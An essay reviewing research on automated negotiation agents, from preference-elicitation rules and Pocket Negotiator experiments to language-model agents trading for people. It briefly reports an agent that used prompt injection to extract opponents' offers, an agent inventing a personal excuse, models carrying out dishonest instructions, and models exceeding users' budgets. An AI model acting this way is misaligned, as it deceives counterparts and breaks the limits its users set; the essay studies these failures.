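Asking users for a full profile of their preferences in advance takes time, and many of the answers will concern deals that never come up. An agent could instead start with a rough idea of what its user wants and ask further questions while it negotiates. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), which Jonker co-wrote, recommends this approach to avoid "elicitation fatigue". The agent then has to decide which questions are worth bothering the user with, and some of Jonker's collaborators have developed rules for this in papers of their own.

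Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, assume that the agent can ask for the exact utility of any deal, but that each question lowers the final utility. The agent starts with a probability distribution for the utility of each deal and an estimate of how likely the opponent is to accept it. It can propose or accept a deal only after asking for its utility.

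For each deal, the agent calculates a break-even value *z*. If the agent already had an option worth *z*, the expected improvement from asking about the deal would exactly equal the cost *c* of the question:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Here *X* is the value of proposing the deal, allowing for the chance that the opponent refuses. The agent asks about the deal with the highest *z* if that *z* is higher than the value of the best option it already knows. It repeats this until no remaining deal meets that condition. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that this rule is optimal for a person who pays to open boxes with unknown contents, and Baarslag and Gerding show that their problem has the same form.

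In their example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice shortly before the deadline. Having no deal is worth 0.2, and each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. The supplier has offered a risky deal worth anything from 0 to 1 and a safe one worth between 0.4 and 0.6. A third deal would be worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but there is only a 50% chance that the supplier would accept it. The break-even values are about 0.37 for the risky deal, 0.30 for the safe one and 0.325 for the third.

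The agent therefore asks about the risky deal first, although the safe one has the same average utility of 0.5. The risky deal's wider range makes the question more valuable, because the agent can take the deal if the answer is good and look elsewhere if it is bad. If Alice values the risky deal above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, it asks about the third deal and proposes it.

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. The rule earned more than the other practical strategies when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about every deal. Once a question cost about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away with the reservation value of 0.25. That result partly reflects the assumption that an agent must ask about a deal before proposing it.

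Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, drop that assumption. Their agent can propose deals of uncertain utility, and it asks narrower questions, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.7. To value a question, the agent finds its best plan of offers for each possible answer, averages the expected utilities of these plans, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected utility of its best plan without asking. It asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of asking, and if several questions qualify, it chooses the one with the largest net gain.

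In the job example, suppose the employee's agent has one proposal left and knows that the employer will accept either compromise. The agent assigns an 80% probability to the employee's weights being 0.4 for salary and 0.6 for home working, and a 20% probability to the reverse. Proposing home working without asking has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the agent first asks which issue matters more, it can always pick the compromise worth 0.6. Asking therefore raises expected utility by 0.04, so the agent should ask only if bothering the employee reduces utility by less than that. If the employer would never agree to the raise, the answer could not change the proposal, so asking would gain nothing.

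Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent on GENIUS in three domains from the 2012 ANAC. At every question cost they tried, it did better than agents that chose the questions expected to reduce their uncertainty most. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the maximum utility. However, the agent considers only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that would be useful only in combination with another.

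The agent also needs a fixed list of possible questions. *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) removes this requirement by calculating the best threshold to ask about for each deal. In ten ANAC domains with 11 to 1,001 outcomes, this method chose more informative questions but raised utility only slightly. Its advantage over Mohammad and Nakadai's faster version of Baarslag and Kaisers's approach was statistically significant only when a question cost less than 0.035. The method was slower in large domains because its computing time grew roughly with the square of the number of outcomes.

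Mohammad and Nakadai note that their method, like almost all others of this kind, does not use the internal structure of the utility function. In the job example, an agent that learns that home working without the raise is worth 0.6 could infer that the raise without home working is worth 0.4, since the two weights add up to 1. A method that treats the outcomes separately has to ask about both. *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation* (2024) instead describes the user's whole utility function with a limited set of numbers and looks for the questions that most reduce the uncertainty about them. ANAC had already taken up the problem in its 2020 Automated Negotiation League, where agents received only a partial ranking of the outcomes and could ask their user for more at a penalty, according to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*.

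The simulated users in the experiments by Baarslag and Gerding, Baarslag and Kaisers, and Mohammad and Nakadai had a definite utility for every deal and reported it truthfully. This fits poorly with the premise that people construct their preferences when asked. In their 2017 paper, Jonker and her co-authors warned that people may reverse their preferences depending on what they compare an outcome with, and that in a negotiation they often compare it with what the other side seems to be getting. An employee might value working from home less after hearing how much office rent it would save the employer. The employee's answer would then depend on when the agent asks, but the decision rules account only for how much the question bothers the user.

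In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) tested an agent with real users, learning which personal data they were willing to share with service providers. Participants shared data 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate as when they had to accept or refuse all of a service's requests, and they did not regret their decisions more. This supports letting users negotiate, but it does not show how much learning their preferences helped.

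### Testing the Pocket Negotiator with people

In an early experiment, half the participants had the Pocket Negotiator's full support and the other half had none. Jonker and colleagues reported in 2017 that the supported participants did at least as well as the others in most cases, but gave no figures. Aydoğan and Jonker provide much more detail in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes* (2023).

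They had 80 students negotiate the same job contract twice against the same program, once with bidding support and once without. About half began with support. The contract had six issues, including salary, working hours and a lease car. With support, students could see how good each bid was for both sides, click on bids along the estimated Pareto frontier, or ask for a suggestion. Without it, they could only enter their own offers.

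| Group | Students | Utility without support | Utility with support | Better with support | Worse with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | 0.438 | 0.515 | 19 | 2 |
| Industrial engineering | 22 | 0.421 | 0.440 | 10 | 8 |
| Business administration | 34 | 0.544 | 0.565 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 0.478 | 0.516 | 45 | 18 |

Average utility rose by 0.038, or about 8%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.0003). When the student groups were analyzed separately, only the computer science students gained significantly. The paper reports that 44 students in total did better with support, but its rows add up to 45. Only 45 is consistent with 80 participants, since 15 others did equally well both times and two reached no agreement in either session.

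The average number of Pareto-optimal offers per student rose from about 2.4 to 5.9. Much of this increase came from the interface, because clicking on the frontier automatically produced such an offer. The smaller rise in utility better measures what the students gained, since a Pareto-optimal offer can still be a bad deal for the person who makes it.

Training may explain some of the differences between the groups. The business students had taken a negotiation course, and even without support they did better than the computer scientists with it. The engineers had no lecture on negotiation and no introduction to the system. Those who used the support in their first session averaged 0.375, compared with 0.506 for those who first had a session without it. But the groups also differed in field of study, and the business students attended a different university, so the experiment cannot isolate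 the effect of training.

Aydoğan and Jonker also conclude that support counteracts mental fatigue. Students who began without support improved in the second session, while in two of the three groups those who began with support did worse in the second. But the same pattern would appear if support helped and fatigue played no part. The experiment had no group that negotiated twice without support, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

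Nine students neither clicked on the frontier nor asked for a suggestion. They averaged 0.42 in the supported session, compared with 0.53 for the other 71. More capable or more motivated students may have been more likely to use these features, so the gap does not show how much the features helped. Aydoğan and Jonker recommend that such systems offer advice without waiting for a request. This seems sensible, but they could not separately measure the effect of the displays that were always visible.

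The experiment tested bidding advice, not preference elicitation. The researchers gave the students their own preferences and a profile of the employer, which they described as an estimate although it was correct and complete. A real user's profile could contain errors that would distort the advice. If the employee's weights were swapped in the small job example, the system would calculate utilities of 0.6 for the employee and 0.3 for the employer from the raise alone, and 0.4 and 0.7 from home working alone. Neither deal would look better for both sides, so the Pocket Negotiator would place both on its estimated Pareto frontier and could recommend the raise, even though both parties would actually be better off with home working.

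## What it takes for an agent to represent a person

The Pocket Negotiator leaves the decision to its user, who may notice that a recommended deal looks wrong. An agent that closes deals by itself lacks this safeguard, so an error in its model of the user ends up in the contract. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Michael Kaisers, Enrico Gerding, Jonker and Jonathan Gratch considered what people would need from such an agent before relying on it. They judged in 2017 that fully autonomous negotiators were "still a thing of the future", and that agents of the time could not even renew someone's phone contract.

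### Three dimensions of autonomy

The five researchers distinguish three dimensions of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without human help, self-directedness is the freedom to choose how to pursue a goal, and interdependence is the ability to work with people and respond to them.

Most negotiation systems were strong in only one of self-sufficiency, self-direction and interdependence. A program that places a bid in the last seconds of an eBay auction is self-sufficient, because it runs unattended, but it follows rules its programmer fixed in advance. An ANAC agent is self-directed, because it forms its own view of the opponent and decides what to offer, but it usually does not have to find out what its principal wants, because the competition's organisers supply the preference profile. Negotiation support systems such as Inspire and the Pocket Negotiator, which assist and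 train people, are interdependent by design, but the person still makes the decisions.

Baarslag, Jonker and their co-authors argue that researchers had mostly advanced the three dimensions separately, and that this may explain why agents that truly represent people were so slow to appear. They acknowledge some work that combined the dimensions. Their claim is a general assessment rather than a measured result, because they did not set out to survey the field.

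### Keeping up with the user and the domain

An agent can learn more about the user by asking questions as it negotiates, but the terms of a deal are only part of why people accept it. The 2017 paper cites a questionnaire by Jared Curhan and colleagues that also covers things a utility function for salary and home working leaves out: whether people lost face, whether the other side listened, and whether the negotiation laid the foundation for a good relationship.

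The agent also needs an accurate model of the domain, but the authors see a conflict between accuracy and clarity. A layperson can follow a simple model, but it may give bids the wrong value. For example, a lease car may be worth much less to an employee who works from home, and a linear additive function cannot express that. A model that includes such connections can become so complicated that calculating the utility of even one bid is computationally intractable. The authors suggest giving the agent the complex model and showing the user a simpler one, but they leave open how much the user would lose through the simplification. They also expect that experts will have to build the models, and that this could become a job. An estate agent, for instance, might supply the knowledge that house-buying agents need.

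Preferences can also change. Most research deals with single negotiations, but an agent that buys a household's electricity might work from the same preference profile for months. If it never checks the profile with the user, it will pursue goals the user no longer has. The authors recommend asking the user again whenever the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, which extends the rule that Baarslag and Kaisers developed for questions within one negotiation.

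Suppose the employee's agent in the job example can get either compromise from the employer, and the right one has a utility of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. If there is a 5% chance each month that the employee's two priorities swap, the chance that the profile is out of date is about 14% after three months and 17% after four. Asking again raises expected utility by 0.2 times that chance, which is 0.027 after three months and 0.034 after four. If each question reduces utility by 0.03, the agent should wait until the fourth month to ask. This calculation requires an estimate of how fast the user's preferences change, which the agent can only learn by asking that user more than once.

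Long-term use also lets agents trade favours over time. A household that needs electricity tonight may have only money to offer its neighbour, but it can promise to return the favour another day. This turns haggling over a single issue into an exchange from which both can gain. However, neither household knows exactly what it will need later. Reputation scores could encourage agents to repay favours. A virtual currency could keep track of what is owed, but someone would have to decide how much each agent starts with and what happens when an agent runs out.

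### Handing back control and explaining risk

Users have to trust an agent enough to let it act. Baarslag, Jonker and their co-authors point to human representatives such as union negotiators, who can make deals only within certain margins and must consult a higher authority about anything else. They see each side as a team of at least one person and one agent. The agent does most of the work of finding possible agreements and brings them to the person for feedback. When, how and how often to hand over control were open research questions. ANAC plans a league for human-agent teams in 2027, which could provide some evidence.

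People also need to know what could happen if they let the agent continue. For small risks, Jonker and her co-authors consider a range of possible outcomes enough, like the price range that Uber gives for a ride. For larger ones, they recommend measures such as conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose an agent is renewing an energy contract. In 95 of 100 simulated negotiations the yearly bill averages €1,000, and in the other five it averages €1,600. The overall average is €1,030, but the conditional value at risk for the worst 5% is €1,600, which a household on a tight budget needs to know. The real worst case may be higher if the agent meets a kind of opponent that the simulation left out.

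### Unpredictable to the opponent, clear to the user

An agent whose behaviour its user can predict may also be easy for an opponent to exploit. In 2001, Nick Jennings and colleagues called for predictable agents. The 2017 authors instead require transparency, arguing that unpredictable behaviour is desirable as a tactic, "as long as the consequences are transparently explained to the user".

This argument works best when agents exchange nothing but bids, as in GENIUS. Varying the bids keeps an opponent from waiting out a fixed schedule of concessions, and it doesn't deceive anyone about the facts, since a bid is only an offer. But while the agent benefits from hiding how far it will concede, it doesn't benefit from hiding what it cares about most. If the employee's bids vary at random, the employer cannot tell that working from home matters more to the employee than the raise, and may offer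 the raise instead, which is worse for both.

The opponent also needs to know that the other side's factual statements are true and that it will keep the agreement. Explaining the consequences to the user does not protect this interest in honest dealing. The authors recognise that agents need their counterparts to accept them as much as their users, but they do not work out what limits this places on unpredictable tactics.

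Some later evidence suggests that openness can help people who delegate to agents built on large language models, programs that can converse and follow written instructions. According to *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei (2025) found that experts who cared about others could out-compete selfish ones by delegating their choices to a language model with a transparent objective. Without that transparency, consumers trusted language-model experts less than human ones.

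Conversation also makes it harder to keep secrets from the opponent. A GENIUS agent only sends bids, so nobody can ask it for its reservation value, but a language model may reveal its value when asked. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and they played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that made opponents reveal what they might offer. It ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction.

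The overall ranking counted the opponents' satisfaction, so this agent did not win. The winner analysed each negotiation in detail beforehand and had safeguards against revealing its analysis to the opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. An agent can evidently keep its plans private and still leave the other side satisfied. But the competition rewarded satisfaction directly, whereas a real seller who expects never to meet the buyer again has less reason to care whether the buyer is satisfied.

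Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while more dominant agents got more. Participants chose their own instructions, so the friendly agents may have differed in other ways. The satisfaction ratings in this analysis came from agents, although Vaccaro and colleagues found that these ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (r = 0.54).

### Whether an agent should lie for its user

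Baarslag, Jonker and their co-authors ask whether an agent should lie for its user. They write that human lawyers may lie for their clients, and to some extent should. This overstates what American legal ethics allows. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact, although statements about price or the settlement a client would accept ordinarily do not count as such. An agent negotiating an employee's salary under the same rules could bluff about the lowest salary the employee would take, but could not invent a rival job offer.

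Jonker and her co-authors hold the user responsible for the agent's objectives (what it should achieve) and its principles (how it should achieve them). To feel that responsibility, a user has to understand what the agent is doing, which is another reason for transparency. They suspect that people may call for ethical agents and then abandon them when ethics costs money. They also cite evidence that people may care less about fairness when they negotiate through a human intermediary, but other research suggesting that people may act more ethically through computer agents.

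*Do as I say, not as I do* (2016), by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Gratch, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who had an agent play for them showed more concern for fairness than people who played directly. But people were more selfish towards an agent that represented someone else than towards another person. When both sides use agents, the two effects work against each other.

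*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants reported die rolls, either directly or through a program, and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave the program explicit rules and no more than 16% when they only set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. In further experiments with written instructions, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

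The experiments measure different things. A proposer in the ultimatum game divides money with another player, who may refuse, while a false die report costs only the experimenters. Neither task is a negotiation over several rounds. Still, the die-roll results expose a weakness in the 2017 answer. Someone who tells an agent to maximise profit gives it an objective but no principles, and this is how most of the participants came to cheat. If the agent had to ask outright whether it may mislead the other side, its user would find that choice harder to avoid.

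### Language-model agents that buy and sell for people

Autonomous agents already negotiate for companies and individuals, at least for limited tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using a system from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded ordinary belongings in 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without anyone having to approve them. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

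One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Letting him decide before the purchase, as the 2017 paper proposed, would probably have prevented this. Anthropic also does not recommend deploying agents without human involvement. Another agent, discussing a day out with an employee's dog, claimed to have been busy moving house. Anthropic attributes such inventions to Claude playing the role of a human online. It is hard to hold users responsible for a lie they did not request and could not have foreseen.

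Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how accurately agents represented their users' preferences. Employees in six offices had a five-minute chat with Claude about their taste in books, and their agents then traded books on their behalf. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking put 61% of the pairs in the same order. Random guessing would achieve 50%, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. This supports the 2017 authors' emphasis on preference elicitation.

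An agent can also fail when its instructions are clear. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer was instructed to get the lowest price and reject anything over its budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The seller had to reject any price below cost.

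| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, where overspending would hurt a user most. The model o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. Overspending violates the requirement that an agent act only within the margins its user has set. Ordinary software can check a budget before any payment, so nobody has to rely on the language model to enforce it.

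Other failures were less clear-cut. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Others kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, up to the limit of 30 rounds. Buyers also won smaller discounts when they had more money, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of this gap is built in, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can stay within budget only by getting a discount.

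The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The disadvantage of having a weaker agent than the other side may last longer. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that all the selected pairings had completed. Relative to the prices DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself, weaker buyers paid it about 1 to 2% more, and weaker sellers accepted 7 to 14% less. The sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their prices, since their costs stay the same.

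Anthropic found a similar gap with newer models. In two parallel runs of its market, it secretly assigned each participant, with equal probability, either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. They sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

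This is a problem for transparency as described in the 2017 paper. An agent could correctly explain the range of deals it might reach, and its user would still not know that a better agent could get more. An outside standard would help, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes one for procurement. It compares agents' decisions with a game-theoretic equilibrium to identify when an agent gives value away or destroys it through delay. This method suits only domains simple enough for equilibrium analysis.

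Users may also have less influence over how their agents negotiate than the 2017 paper assumed. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling or, after allowing for higher asking prices, on the prices it got. In *Project Swap*, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Instructions did make a difference in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, but its participants had days to test and refine detailed strategies, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned their wishes in a short interview. If most users give only brief instructions, much of an agent's conduct will depend on the company that trained its model, and the 2017 paper's division of responsibility leaves that company out.
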